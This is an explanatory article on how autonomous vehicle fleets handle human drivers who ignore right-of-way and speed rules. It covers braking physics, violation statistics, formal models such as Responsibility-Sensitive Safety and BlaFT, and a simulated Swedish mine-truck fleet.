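# How autonomous vehicle fleets should respond to human drivers who ignore right-of-way and speed rules

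## The problem, the possible responses and how they are measured

An autonomous vehicle (AV) does all the driving itself within the conditions it was designed for. AVs carry passengers in cities and haul ore in mines, mostly in mixed traffic, where they share the road or site with vehicles driven by people. Some of those people run red lights, pull out in front of others or drive well above the speed limit. Fleet operators have to decide how their AVs should respond. Giving way delays the AVs and may encourage more rule-breaking, but driving as if everyone followed the rules will eventually lead to a crash.

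In a simple case, an AV is driving at 50 km/h on a main road and approaches a crossing where it has priority. A human-driven car is approaching on the side road, also at 50 km/h, and is not slowing for the give-way sign. Its driver may be about to brake hard, may have missed the sign, or may have decided to go first. The AV's software cannot determine which, with three or four seconds left before the crossing.

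Right of way, or priority, determines who goes first where two paths meet. The area of road that both paths cross is called the conflict zone. A driver commits a priority violation by going first when the rules give priority to someone else. A speed violation usually means driving above the limit, but in the mine simulation discussed later, the offending driver travels far slower than the surrounding traffic.

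Priority is a weaker entitlement than many drivers suppose. California's standard civil jury instructions define it as the other party's duty to let you go first, and add that you must still use reasonable care to avoid an accident. The British Highway Code sets out when drivers should give way but never grants a right of way, and it tells drivers to give way whenever that can help to avoid an incident. Under section 11 of Germany's road traffic regulations, a driver who has priority must forgo it when the traffic situation demands. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a California rule for AVs, under which manufacturers must certify that their technology complies with the state's Vehicle Code "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of occupants or other road users. Having priority would therefore be little defence for an operator whose AV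 drove into a crash that it could have avoided.

### Two kinds of fleet

In a coordinated fleet, a shared coordinator sets the order, speed or routes of the vehicles. *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli, 2020) defines coordination as decision making that orchestrates vehicles' actions towards a goal they could not reach, or not reach as well, alone. It also distinguishes vehicles with a common goal, such as those of one company, from self-interested vehicles that compete for the same intersection. When a human driver breaks the rules, the coordinator of a fleet with a common goal can hold back a truck that is still far from the violator, so that the truck ahead of it has room to slow. It can also accept a long delay for one vehicle if this reduces the loss to the fleet as a whole.

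A robotaxi company's cars are a fleet in a looser sense. Each car controls its own braking, but all of them run the same driving software. If that software brakes for every car that noses out of a side street, drivers across the city can learn to count on it. A flaw in the software also affects every car. One update can change how the whole fleet behaves, which no authority can do with a city's human drivers. A company may also route its cars centrally, in which case they are a fleet in both senses.

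### The possible responses

For the AV at the crossing there are six broad options.

- It can drive on as planned and not react to the violation at all, as an unmodified fleet does; simulations use such a fleet as their baseline.
- It can let the violator go first and slow only as much as that takes, which is priority reassignment.
- It can make an early stop, halting at once, even far from the conflict zone, until the violator has passed.
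- It can take another path so that it neither meets nor follows the violator (rerouting).
- It can assert its priority, holding its speed or edging forward to make plain that it will not give way, while keeping enough braking in reserve in case the other driver comes anyway.
- It can keep larger margins at all times, before anyone has broken a rule; Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances and proper responses, is one way of working out how large they should be.

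These options belong to different levels of driving. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues use a standard division into operational behaviour (moment-to-moment control of speed and spacing), tactical behaviour (whether and when to overtake or change lanes) and strategic behaviour (the route, or whether to make the trip). Rerouting is strategic and requires warning well before the encounter. A vehicle can start slowing for a violator much later, though there is still a limit to how late.

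### Stopping distance and the moment of detection

A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is *v*/2, so the distance it covers is

*d* = *v*² / (2*a*)

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), firm braking at 3 m/s² stops the AV in 32 metres, and emergency braking at 6 m/s² stops it in 16 metres. Each half second of delay before the brakes act adds 7 metres. Braking distance increases with the square of speed, so even modest speeding lengthens it considerably. A car doing 35 mph on a 25 mph street needs almost twice the braking distance of a car at the limit, and one doing 80 mph on a 65 mph freeway needs about 50% more.

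The same formula, rearranged, gives the braking rate needed to stop within a given distance. If the AV detects the violation 60 metres before the conflict zone, it can stop by braking gently, at 1.6 m/s². At 30 metres it needs 3.2 m/s², and at 20 metres 4.8 m/s². At 10 metres it needs 9.6 m/s², which is roughly the limit for good tyres on dry asphalt and not achievable on a wet road. Without braking, the AV would travel from the first of these positions to the last in 3.6 seconds.

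Early detection also makes milder responses possible. Suppose the violator will have cleared the conflict zone if the AV arrives two seconds later than planned. An AV 60 metres away can create that delay by braking at 3 m/s² to about 32 km/h and continuing at that speed. At 30 metres, the same delay requires almost a full stop, so priority reassignment no longer has an advantage over an emergency halt.

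Evidence of a violation comes late. A driver on the side road who intends to stop can wait until 32 metres before the line and then brake firmly. Up to that point, a law-abiding driver and a violator look the same. Between 32 and 16 metres, the driver may be a violator or just a late braker. Below 16 metres, even emergency braking will not stop the car at the line. If the AV is also 16 metres from the crossing and its software waits until then to react, it has a little over one second left and must brake at 6 m/s² without delay. Software that reacts sooner will sometimes brake for people who were going to stop anyway. No threshold avoids both late reactions and unnecessary braking, though slower driving and a clear view down the side road reduce them.

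### How often people break these rules

Direct counts of red-light running are old but consistent. *Red light running*, Hu's summary for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, cites a 2003 analysis of 19 intersections without cameras in four US states, where drivers ran red lights 3.2 times an hour at each intersection. An earlier study of five busy intersections in Fairfax, Virginia, found a similar rate of one every 20 minutes.

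At such a rate, if an AV is exposed for five seconds at each crossing, someone runs the light in that window about once in 225 crossings. By this rough calculation, a thousand AVs that each pass 200 signals a day would together meet around 900 violations daily. This surely overstates the number of dangerous encounters, since many violators do not cross the AV's path and many enter just after the light changes, before the cross traffic has moved. Hu notes that a violation is more likely to end in a crash the longer the light has been red. Still, even a hundredth of that number, about nine a day, would make dangerous encounters routine for the fleet, whereas a single motorist has them only occasionally.

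*2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index* (Zhang and Steinbach, 2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 2,699 active US drivers, conducted for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in the summer of 2025. In the survey, 28% said that in the previous 30 days they had driven through a light that had just turned red when they could have stopped safely. Some 48% said they had driven 15 mph over the limit on a freeway, and 37% said they had driven 10 mph over on a residential street. Most of the red-light runners had done it just once, and under 2% of all drivers did it fairly often or regularly, compared with 13% for freeway speeding. Ignorance of the danger does not explain much of this, since 78% rated running such a light as very or extremely dangerous. People tend to understate conduct that others disapprove of, so the true shares are probably higher.

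According to the British government's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*, 43% of cars exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads in 2024, compared with 44% on motorways and 9% on single carriageways with the national speed limit. These figures are based on measured speeds in free-flowing traffic, where drivers can choose how fast to go. An AV that keeps to the limit on a free-flowing 30 mph road is therefore slower than a large minority of the cars around it.

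Speeding accounts for by far the largest share of the deaths. *Speeding* (2026), from the US federal road-safety agency NHTSA, counts 11,288 deaths in speeding-related crashes in 2024, or 29% of all US road deaths. The agency's preliminary estimate for 2025 is 10,035, a fall of 11% (Carrier Management, 2026), which would be about 27% of the 36,640 road deaths it projects for that year. These figures use a broad definition that covers any crash in which police charged a driver with a speeding offence or recorded racing, excess speed or driving too fast for conditions as a factor. They therefore include deaths that no AV's response could have prevented, such as that of a driver who slides off an icy bend alone.

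Red-light running killed 1,119 people in the United States in 2024, up from 711 in 2014, according to Insurance Institute data that the traffic-camera company Verra Mobility cites in *National Stop on Red Week 2026*. The 2024 deaths were nearly 3% of the year's road deaths. About half of the people killed in these crashes in 2023 were pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles hit by red-light runners, according to Hu.

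Official records mostly include failures to yield only after a crash. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* reports that 7.9% of the 57,939 drivers in fatal crashes in 2023 had failed to yield the right of way and 4.4% had disobeyed a sign, a signal or an officer. The contributing factors are unknown for more than a third of the drivers, and among the rest, about 12% had failed to yield. The National Safety Council's *Improper Driving and Road Rage*, which analyzes the same federal database, reports failure to yield for 8.4% of vehicles in fatal crashes, close to NHTSA's 7.9% of drivers.

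### Measuring safety and efficiency

Mariani and colleagues judge any scheme for coordinating vehicles by its safety, liveness and quality. Safety means that something bad, such as a collision at an intersection, never happens or happens only with a bounded probability. Liveness means that something good eventually happens, which at an intersection means that every vehicle gets across. Liveness is easy to overlook, but a safety measure alone would not detect an AV that stops for a violator and never sets off again. Quality is how well the scheme works, for instance how much delay it causes.

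Researchers running simulations and track tests usually measure safety in collisions per violation, by staging the violation many times and counting the runs that end in a crash. Operating records give crashes per mile. Deaths are too rare to judge most fleets by. Carrier Management reports a US rate of 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first three months of 2026, and at that rate a fleet would average about 0.1 deaths in ten million miles. Evaluators therefore look at lesser crashes and near misses. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, most of whom work at the robotaxi company Waymo, list time-to-collision and hard braking among the usual measures. Time-to-collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Hard braking is easy to log but difficult to interpret here, because the count includes cases where an AV was right to brake sharply for a violator.

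A mine or delivery operator measures efficiency by counting completed missions, such as loads hauled in a shift. Traffic engineers prefer to measure delay, the extra seconds a trip takes compared with an undisturbed one, or throughput, the number of vehicles that pass in an hour.

Figures in different units cannot be compared without further information. Suppose a simulated fleet has 5 collisions per 100 violations and a robotaxi fleet has 2 crashes per million miles. Even if every robotaxi crash began with a violation, the comparison depends on how often the robotaxis encountered violations. At one violation per 1,000 miles, they crashed in 0.2% of encounters, which is 1/25 of the simulated fleet's rate. At one per 100,000 miles, they crashed in 20% of encounters, which is four times the simulated fleet's rate. The frequency of encounters is usually the missing figure, since operators publish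 their mileage far more readily than their encounters with violators.

Efficiency figures have the same problem. A 20-second stop on an empty road adds 20 seconds of delay but does not reduce throughput. In a full lane with a car every two seconds, the same stop reduces throughput by ten vehicles. For a haul truck on a half-hour cycle, it may not change the number of loads in the shift. The most reliable comparisons are between responses within one study, each measured against that study's own unmodified fleet. Weighing a collision against an hour of lost production also requires a price for the collision, which few of the engineering studies set.

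## Formal models of what an AV may assume about other drivers

An AV in the middle lane of a busy highway has cars ahead of it, behind it and on both sides. If their drivers all steered into it at once, it could not escape. An AV that had to be safe against everything other drivers are physically able to do would have to stay parked. To drive, it has to assume some limits on what they will do, for example that the car ahead will not stop instantly, or that the car on the side road will brake for its sign. Human drivers learn such assumptions from experience and seldom put numbers on them, but engineers have to, and several formal models now do so. The models differ most in what the AV should do once another driver has broken an assumption.

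### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), working at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed the best known of these models, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They reckoned that society would accept AVs only if their rate of fatal crashes were a thousandth of that of human drivers, which is roughly one per million hours of driving. Demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the software. They therefore sought a proof that an AV will never cause a crash, since nobody can prove that it will never be hit.

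RSS turns the legal duty of care into formulas, starting from five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as given and not taken, be careful where you cannot see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The rule about hitting from behind leads to a minimum following distance. Suppose an AV travels at speed *v* behind a car travelling at speed *u*. The leader brakes as hard as the model allows, at a rate *B*. The AV takes *t* seconds to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at a rate *a* for all of that time. It then brakes at a rate *b* until it stops. The gap between the two cars must be at least

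*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

The term *vt* is the distance the AV covers at its present speed before it responds, and ½*at*² is the extra distance from accelerating during that time. The third term is the AV's braking distance from the higher speed it has then reached. The last term is the leader's braking distance, which is subtracted because the leader also moves forward while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The AV must always be able to brake at *b*, though it may brake harder. *B* is the hardest braking the AV has to allow for from the leader.

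Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The following car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the leader brakes at up to 8 m/s². The four terms are 7.5, 0.25, 32 and 14.1 metres, and subtracting the last from the sum of the others gives a minimum gap of 25.7 metres. If every car in the lane is 5 metres long and keeps exactly this gap, about 1,760 cars an hour pass a given point. The table shows how the result changes with the assumption about the leader.

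| Hardest braking expected of the leader | Minimum gap | Flow per lane |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 25.7 m | about 1,760 cars an hour |
| 10 m/s² | 28.5 m | about 1,610 cars an hour |
| Leader stops on the spot | 39.8 m | about 1,210 cars an hour |

Response time matters even more. If it doubles to one second while the leader's limit stays at 8 m/s², the gap grows to 38.1 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. A high value of *B* covers more of what real drivers do but makes the AV drive very defensively, and an unlimited value would make it treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. They think regulators should choose the values.

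If the leader brakes harder than the AV assumed, a crash does not necessarily follow, because the formula combines several unlucky circumstances that rarely all occur together. Suppose the AV has planned for the leader to brake at 8 m/s² and the leader brakes at 10 m/s². If the AV was accelerating throughout its response time and then brakes at only 4 m/s², it runs out of room by 2.8 metres and hits the leader at about 17 km/h. It would stop in time if it braked at 4.4 m/s² instead, or if it braked at 4 m/s² but had not been accelerating.

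When the gap falls below the minimum, RSS classes the situation as dangerous and prescribes a proper response. During the response time, the AV may accelerate by no more than *a*. It must then brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off again while the danger lasts. The proof that this works is by induction. The AV starts from a safe gap, and each dangerous period passes without a collision and ends with either a safe gap or the AV at a standstill. The AV calculates a separate acceleration limit for each neighbouring vehicle and follows the strictest. This is why RSS does not require the AV to speed up for a tailgater, since that could conflict with the duty to brake for the car ahead.

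Some evidence suggests that the car-following rule helps in realistic traffic. In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues added RSS to two ordinary car-following controllers and compared them with human drivers in safety-critical events on freeways. RSS made at least 80% of the events less severe. With adjusted RSS parameters, the average minimum time-to-collision in most events rose from around 1.6 seconds to 3.4 seconds with one controller and 4.1 with the other. The adjusted versions also drove faster and kept smaller gaps than the versions with standard settings, so the standard settings were more cautious than necessary. The study tested only car-following events, so it doesn't show whether RSS helps when a driver enters a junction without right-of-way.

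### When another driver takes priority unlawfully

The first RSS test at a crossing is whether the driver without priority can still stop before reaching the other car's path, even after accelerating for the whole response time. As long as that driver can, the AV with priority can drive normally.

In the earlier crossing example, an AV on the main road and a human-driven car on the side road both approach at 50 km/h. With the same acceleration and braking as above, and a response time of one second because a person is driving, the side-road car needs 46 metres to stop. The AV responds in half a second and needs 35. If the two cars are equally far from the crossing, the human driver passes the last safe stopping point first, while the AV can still stop, so RSS requires the AV to give way. The AV must be braking at 4 m/s² no later than half a second after passing its 35-metre mark. If it held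 its speed until then, it would stop about 4 metres short of the crossing.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate the rule that "right of way is given, not taken" with a car stuck in the middle of an intersection after its light has turned red. An approaching driver with a green light must brake for it if there is enough distance to stop. They treat a pedestrian who steps out against the signal in the same way. An approaching driver who is far enough away to stop must do so, but one who is already too close is not responsible for hitting the pedestrian.

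When the cars are already too close and the other driver has failed to make the proper response, the AV must still take evasive action if any is available. It predicts the violator's path by assuming that the car will hold its present acceleration or, if it is slowing down, keep slowing until it stops. The AV then looks for a combination of braking and steering that would avoid a collision with a car on that path and restore a safe distance. The manoeuvre may not break the AV's obligations to anyone else or involve braking harder than following drivers are entitled to expect. If no such manoeuvre exists, RSS requires nothing more. The simple prediction is a weak point, because a violator who notices the AV late may stop in the middle of the crossing, where the AV had planned to steer.

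Of the possible responses, RSS comes closest to priority reassignment with a deadline. The AV decides from distances and speeds, so it does not have to guess what the other driver intends, but it will brake for some drivers who were going to stop. The law-abiding driver who does not brake firmly until 32 metres before the line is by then well past the 46-metre mark, so an AV using these numbers would have to start braking. Assuming a shorter response time or harder braking would reduce such false alarms but leave less room when the driver does go through.

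*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a 2022 introduction to the logic of the model, discusses other ways to make it less conservative. In one extension, the AV may swerve as well as brake, so it needs less distance. The paper also suggests separate rules for different road types and driving cultures, and rules that take account of turn signals.

Speeding causes trouble mainly where the AV cannot see far. Suppose it needs to pull out of a side street past a building that hides the main road. There could always be a hidden car travelling fast enough to make this dangerous, so an AV that assumed the worst would never pull out. RSS lets it assume a top speed for hidden vehicles, which can depend on the place and on who has priority. With a one-second response time and the same braking as before, a human driver needs 46 metres to stop for the emerging AV at 50 km/h and 78 metres at 70 km/h. An AV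 that pulls out with a clear view of 50 metres leaves enough room for drivers who keep to a 50 km/h limit, but not for one doing 70. Because so many drivers speed on free-flowing roads, the posted limit would be a poor choice for the assumed top speed, but a higher value would make the AV edge out more slowly or wait longer.

### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

RSS leaves open which numbers are reasonable. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) addressed that question in its standard 2846, published in 2022. In an overview from that January, IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

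For each of several common situations, the standard lists the quantities a developer must bound. When the AV is following another vehicle, the main one is how hard that vehicle may brake. At an intersection with a clear view, the quantities are how hard and how gently other vehicles may brake, how much they may turn and how long they may take to respond. Where something blocks the view, the list also includes how fast hidden road users may accelerate. The intersection scenario explicitly allows for other road users who violate the right of way or give it up, and a separate scenario covers pedestrians who cross against the signal. Software that assumes nobody will cross against a red light would be hard to reconcile with this standard.

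Red-light running is common enough to meet the definition easily. Entering an intersection ten seconds into the red at twice the speed limit probably meets it too, because this also happens at a measurable rate. The definition has no cut-off, so somebody still has to decide how rare an event must be before an AV may ignore it.

The IEEE overview found only two precedents for regulators setting such numbers by early 2022. German rules let AVs assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², the more cautious of the two braking limits in the table above. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats any need to brake harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency.

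Firm numbers are not always available in the research literature either. The standard's working group reviewed 30 technical documents on how road users move and found maximum speeds for people crossing illegally at intersections that ranged from 4.6 m/s to 12.4 m/s. The higher figure is about as fast as the world's best sprinter, and an AV designed to allow for it everywhere would drive very timidly.

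IEEE's working group excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard, and does not claim that compliance makes the whole system safe in every scenario. A companion IEEE document (2024) gives guidance on choosing values for the assumptions and updating them as a situation develops. IEEE approved a first amendment to the standard in 2025.

### Dropping an assumption when a driver breaks it

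Updating of this kind is central to set-based prediction, which Matthias Althoff, Markus Koschi and colleagues developed at the Technical University of Munich. The software computes every place another vehicle could reach over the next few seconds, given physical limits such as maximum acceleration and, at first, the assumption that its driver obeys traffic rules. The AV then chooses a path that avoids those places at every moment.

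*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes sets of predicted behaviour that initially leave out anything that would make the other party solely responsible for a crash. When the software detects a vehicle breaking a rule, it drops that rule for that vehicle and expands the vehicle's set, but still assumes that others will obey the rule.

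For example, suppose a car is 30 metres from a red light at 50 km/h, and the software looks three seconds ahead. As long as the software treats the car as law-abiding, the car's set ends at the stop line. If the software drops the rule about stopping but still assumes the car will not speed up, the set reaches 12 metres beyond the line. If it also allows for acceleration at 2 m/s², the set reaches 21 metres beyond. The set would then block the path of an AV about to enter the intersection, and the AV would have to slow down.

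The difficulty is deciding when to drop the rule. If the software waits until the car crosses the stop line, the AV may be unable to abandon the path it has planned. Dropping the rule once the car would need implausibly hard braking to stop gives an earlier warning but causes more false alarms. The 2018 paper says that methods of this type can guarantee that an AV will not cause a collision in the next one or two seconds. An emergency stop from 50 km/h at 6 m/s² takes 2.3 seconds, which is longer than the guarantee lasts, so the AV also needs an escape plan, such as a stopping path that it has already checked.

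A coordinated fleet could benefit more from this method than a single car. If one truck in a mine detects a driver ignoring a give-way sign, the coordinator could drop the assumption about that driver for every truck on the site. Trucks that have not yet encountered the driver would then have more time to react.

### Violations that leave no safe choice

A human driver's violation can leave an AV unable to avoid a crash. In *Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow*, Qi (2024) analyzes an AV that complies with RSS and has human-driven vehicles in front of it and behind it. If one of those drivers disregards the safety rules, the AV may have to either hit the vehicle in front or be hit by the one behind. Qi extends the analysis to a line of any number of vehicles, where one violation makes at least one crash between neighbouring vehicles inevitable.

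A numerical example, again only for illustration, shows how this can happen. Three vehicles are travelling at 15 m/s. A human driver follows the AV at 10 metres, which is much too close. Another driver cuts in 12 metres ahead of the AV and brakes at 8 m/s². The AV responds in half a second. The driver behind takes one second to react to the AV's braking, then brakes at 6 m/s². The AV must brake at 6.1 m/s² or more to avoid hitting the car in front, but at 4.7 m/s² or less to avoid being hit from behind.

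Under RSS, the AV brakes for the car in front, and the tailgater is responsible for the rear-end crash. A court would probably agree, but assigning responsibility to the tailgater does not prevent the crash.

Qi proposes a "human-error-tolerant" strategy in which AVs leave an additional gap and prepare to brake moderately. In the example, just over 5 metres more between the AV and the car that cut in would let the AV brake at a rate that avoids a collision with either that car or the one behind. Using recorded trajectories of real traffic, Qi calculates that the strategy would cut the risk from human error by 80% if half of all vehicles were AVs that followed it. A reduction larger than the AVs' share of traffic is plausible because an AV that can brake gently also protects the driver behind it. However, the 80% figure is an estimate of risk from trajectory data, not a count of crashes avoided.

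The extra room reduces road capacity by an amount that depends on the speed of the surrounding traffic. In the earlier example, if every second vehicle in the lane left 5.2 metres more than the RSS minimum, the flow would fall by 8%, from about 1,760 to about 1,620 vehicles an hour. This assumes that the extra space stays empty. A larger gap also makes it easier for other drivers to cut in, and an AV loses a little more time whenever it drops back to restore its margin.

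### Capacity when cars always keep enough clear road to stop

American common law has a stricter standard for safe distance, the doctrine of assured clear distance ahead, which requires drivers to go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. On a weak reading, a driver only has to avoid hitting the vehicle in front, even if it brakes suddenly. On a strong reading, the driver must also be able to stop for a stationary object hidden by the vehicle in front, such as debris that becomes visible only after that vehicle passes over it.

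Human drivers routinely break this rule. To comply strictly on an unlit road at night, they would have to drive no faster than about 20 mph so that they could stop for a pedestrian in dark clothes. On busy freeways, people follow far more closely than the rule allows and accept a small risk each time. A manufacturer would find it harder to do the same, because its chosen following distance is written in the software and a court could see from the car's sensor logs exactly what happened before a crash.

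Strict compliance would reduce the number of cars a freeway lane can carry. The US Highway Capacity Manual puts the maximum flow of a fast freeway lane with human drivers at about 2,400 vehicles an hour, at 53 mph (85 km/h). At that speed, on the strong reading, a lane of identical AVs, each 5 metres long with a response time of 0.4 seconds, would carry about 1,010 cars an hour with comfortable braking at 4 m/s², or about 1,720 with emergency braking at 8 m/s². On the weak reading, the lane would also carry about 1,720 if the AVs plan to brake at 4 m/s² behind a leader that may brake at 8 m/s².

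If the leader and follower were both certain to brake at exactly 8 m/s², the weak reading would allow almost 5,900 cars an hour. That is unrealistic because it leaves no margin for worn tyres or slightly slower brakes, but it shows that most of the lost capacity comes from uncertainty about how well each vehicle can brake. A coordinated fleet of similar vehicles that report their brake condition could recover some of that capacity, but AVs following unfamiliar human-driven cars could not.

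Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered the strong reading and rejected it. At 30 m/s, even with braking at 10 m/s², an AV would have to stay 45 metres behind the car in front, and ordinary highway drivers often keep much less distance than that. RSS therefore lets the AV assume that the driver ahead is also keeping a safe distance from the vehicle in front. If that driver has been tailgating and swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary car, the AV may be unable to stop. Under RSS the AV would not be responsible for hitting the stationary car, and the driver who swerved was not involved in the collision, so there might be nobody who is clearly responsible for the crash.

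*Safe Driving Capacity of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) proposes a measure of traffic flow, "safe driving capacity", that accounts for whether vehicles keep enough distance that they would not be responsible for a rear-end crash. The 2,400 vehicles an hour on today's freeways would rate much lower by this measure.

### A planner designed to avoid blame

If some crashes are unavoidable, a manufacturer may settle for not being blamed for them. In *Blame-Free Motion Planning in Hybrid Traffic*, Park, Andert and Shrivastava present BlaFT, a motion planner designed for this goal. They note that Mercedes-Benz announced in March 2022 that it would accept legal responsibility for its automated driving system, which makes blame-free software valuable. They derive two conditions for avoiding blame from American tort law: the AV must not have caused the crash, and it must not have neglected a chance to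 avoid it.

BlaFT draws two zones along the AV's intended path. The crash envelope covers the distance the AV would travel before stopping with its hardest braking. The response envelope is longer because it assumes the milder braking that drivers normally expect of each other. At 50 km/h, with a half-second response time and braking of 8 and 4 m/s², the crash envelope reaches 21 metres ahead and the response envelope 35 metres. The planner draws the same zones for nearby vehicles, using the worst case within its sensors' margin of error. If the response envelopes overlap, it looks for another path or a lower speed. If the crash envelopes overlap, a collision may be unavoidable, and the AV brakes as hard as it can if the planner finds no way around.

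Park and colleagues offer proofs that no collisions occur if every vehicle runs BlaFT, and that an AV running BlaFT among human drivers is never to blame for a collision. The second result depends heavily on their definition of blame. Under their definitions, a vehicle causes a crash if it lacked the right of way, and it is negligent if overlapping response envelopes had warned it at least one time step earlier. The last line of their derivation drops the negligence condition, which leaves an AV free of blame whenever it is safe or had the right of way. Actual law is stricter, as the Highway Code and California's jury instructions show.

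BlaFT does not predict the movements of vehicles on crossing routes at a signalled intersection, because it assumes they will obey the lights. Suppose an AV is 60 metres from the conflict zone, with a full view of a car approaching a red light at 50 km/h without slowing. The AV could still stop gently, but a planner that ignores crossing traffic would drive on. If the two vehicles collided, the AV would be blameless by Park and colleagues' definition.

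They also simulated an urban loop with a varying mix of BlaFT vehicles and human-driven vehicles, which they programmed to drive unsafely. Collisions fell linearly as the share of BlaFT vehicles rose, and reached zero when no human-driven vehicles remained. One would expect roughly this result if each AV simply replaced a dangerous driver, so it is weak evidence that BlaFT protects anyone from the dangerous drivers who remain. Traffic efficiency improved by up to 34%, but the baseline was chaotic human-driven traffic.

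In the master's thesis on the same planner, Park (2022) criticizes RSS for deciding who goes first by distance to the merge point, which human drivers do not necessarily do. The objection is fair for merges without clear priority, but where a sign or signal gives one road priority, RSS starts from that priority.

Counting only at-fault crashes also distorts safety statistics. Koopman's *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* points out that people who discuss robotaxis sometimes claim "no fatal crashes" when only "no at-fault fatal crashes" is true. A fleet could have an excellent at-fault record and still hit many violators it had time and room to avoid.

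### What the proofs can and cannot show

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a formal proof of the RSS following rule in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The proof covers every speed and every sequence of braking and acceleration that the model allows, which test driving could not do. The paper also translates the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, so that programming errors cannot invalidate it unnoticed. The result covers only movement along the lane, not lane changes or crossings.

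Every such proof shows that there will be no crash if its assumptions hold. In the car-following example, the leader must brake at no more than 8 m/s², the AV must notice within half a second, and the AV's brakes must deliver at least 4 m/s². If worn brakes deliver only 3 m/s², the proof is still correct but no longer applies to this car. The AV then needs a gap of 36 metres instead of 25.7, and if it keeps the shorter gap, in the worst case it hits the leader at about 29 km/h.

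The strongest theorems for RSS and BlaFT show that no one crashes if everyone follows the rules. They help check that the rules don't contradict each other, but a driver who runs a red light violates their main assumption. When some drivers break the rules, the models offer only a more limited guarantee about who would be responsible and a duty to evade that works only when an escape exists, and neither provides a collision rate.

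Estimating a collision rate from a proof requires knowing how often its assumptions fail, which takes data on how hard people brake, how fast they drive past blind corners and how late they enter on red. The assumptions in the proofs determine what to measure. A fleet operator that logs every case of a lead vehicle braking harder than the assumed maximum of 8 m/s² can find out whether that assumption fails once a week or once in ten years, and can change it.

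Simulation is another way to look for failures. *Slow Down, Move Over* runs its code in a simulator with monitors that check whether the simulated cars' behavior still matches the model, and uses any counterexamples to revise the model. But simulated human drivers are themselves a model, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator that predicts crashes accurately for one driving policy may fail for another, because the new policy may confuse people in ways nobody has programmed. For example, if an AV brakes earlier for violators than any human would, people may react in ways that are missing from a simulator built from recordings of human traffic.

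## A simulated mine fleet facing a driver who breaks the rules

In a study published in 2025, researchers at Örebro University in Sweden simulated three autonomous trucks hauling ore through mine tunnels alongside a fourth truck with a simulated human driver. The driver always ignores priority, drives far below the speed limit, or does both. The researchers compared an unmodified fleet with priority reassignment, early stops and rerouting on the same maps. Tunnels suit the comparison because they seldom leave room to swerve, so the autonomous trucks can only slow, stop or take another tunnel.

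Each AV shuttles between a draw point, where it loads ore, and an ore pass, the shaft into which it tips the load. One round trip counts as a mission. The human-driven truck goes back and forth along the main tunnel, so it keeps crossing the AVs' paths. Under the AV-first rule, the human driver must give way to any AV. Under the closest-first rule, which the AVs always obey, the AV nearest to a conflict zone enters it before the other AVs.

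All four trucks have a top speed of 5.6 m/s (20 km/h), which is also the speed limit. They accelerate at 0.3 m/s², brake at 0.5 m/s² and keep a safety distance of 5 metres. Both rates are gentle, and the braking rate matters a great deal.

The researchers used ten maps at each of two levels of connectivity, which is the extent to which the tunnels offer alternative routes. With ten sets of starting positions per map, that makes 100 layouts at each level. They staged three cases:

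- In Case I, the human driver takes priority at intersections but drives at normal speed. The AVs respond with priority reassignment or early stops.
- In Case II, the driver gives way correctly but travels at 1.0 m/s, a slow walking pace. The AVs respond by rerouting.
- In Case III, the driver does both. The AVs respond with reassignment or stops, each with and without rerouting.

Each case also has a baseline with an unmodified fleet. Rerouting needs alternative routes, so the researchers tested it only on the well-connected maps. In all, they ran 1,700 simulations of 30 minutes each, or 850 hours of simulated traffic.

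### How the coordinator decides who goes first

The simulated fleet runs on a coordinator that Örebro researchers had developed earlier for robots of all kinds. *A Loosely-Coupled Approach for Multi-Robot Coordination, Motion Planning and Control*, by Pecora, Andreasson and colleagues, explains how it works. Every vehicle plans its own path, and the coordinator computes the strip of floor that the vehicle's body will sweep. Where two strips overlap, the vehicles could collide, so the coordinator picks one to go first and gives the other a point on its path that it may not pass. If both are heading the same way, this point moves forward as the first vehicle advances, so the second can follow it through the shared stretch. If they are heading in opposite directions, the second vehicle waits until the first has left the shared stretch.

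The coordinator can change the order while the vehicles are moving if neither has entered the shared stretch and the one that now has to wait can still stop before it. A mine truck at full speed needs 5.6² / (2 × 0.5) = 31.4 metres to stop, so the coordinator cannot order one that is 25 metres from an intersection to wait there.

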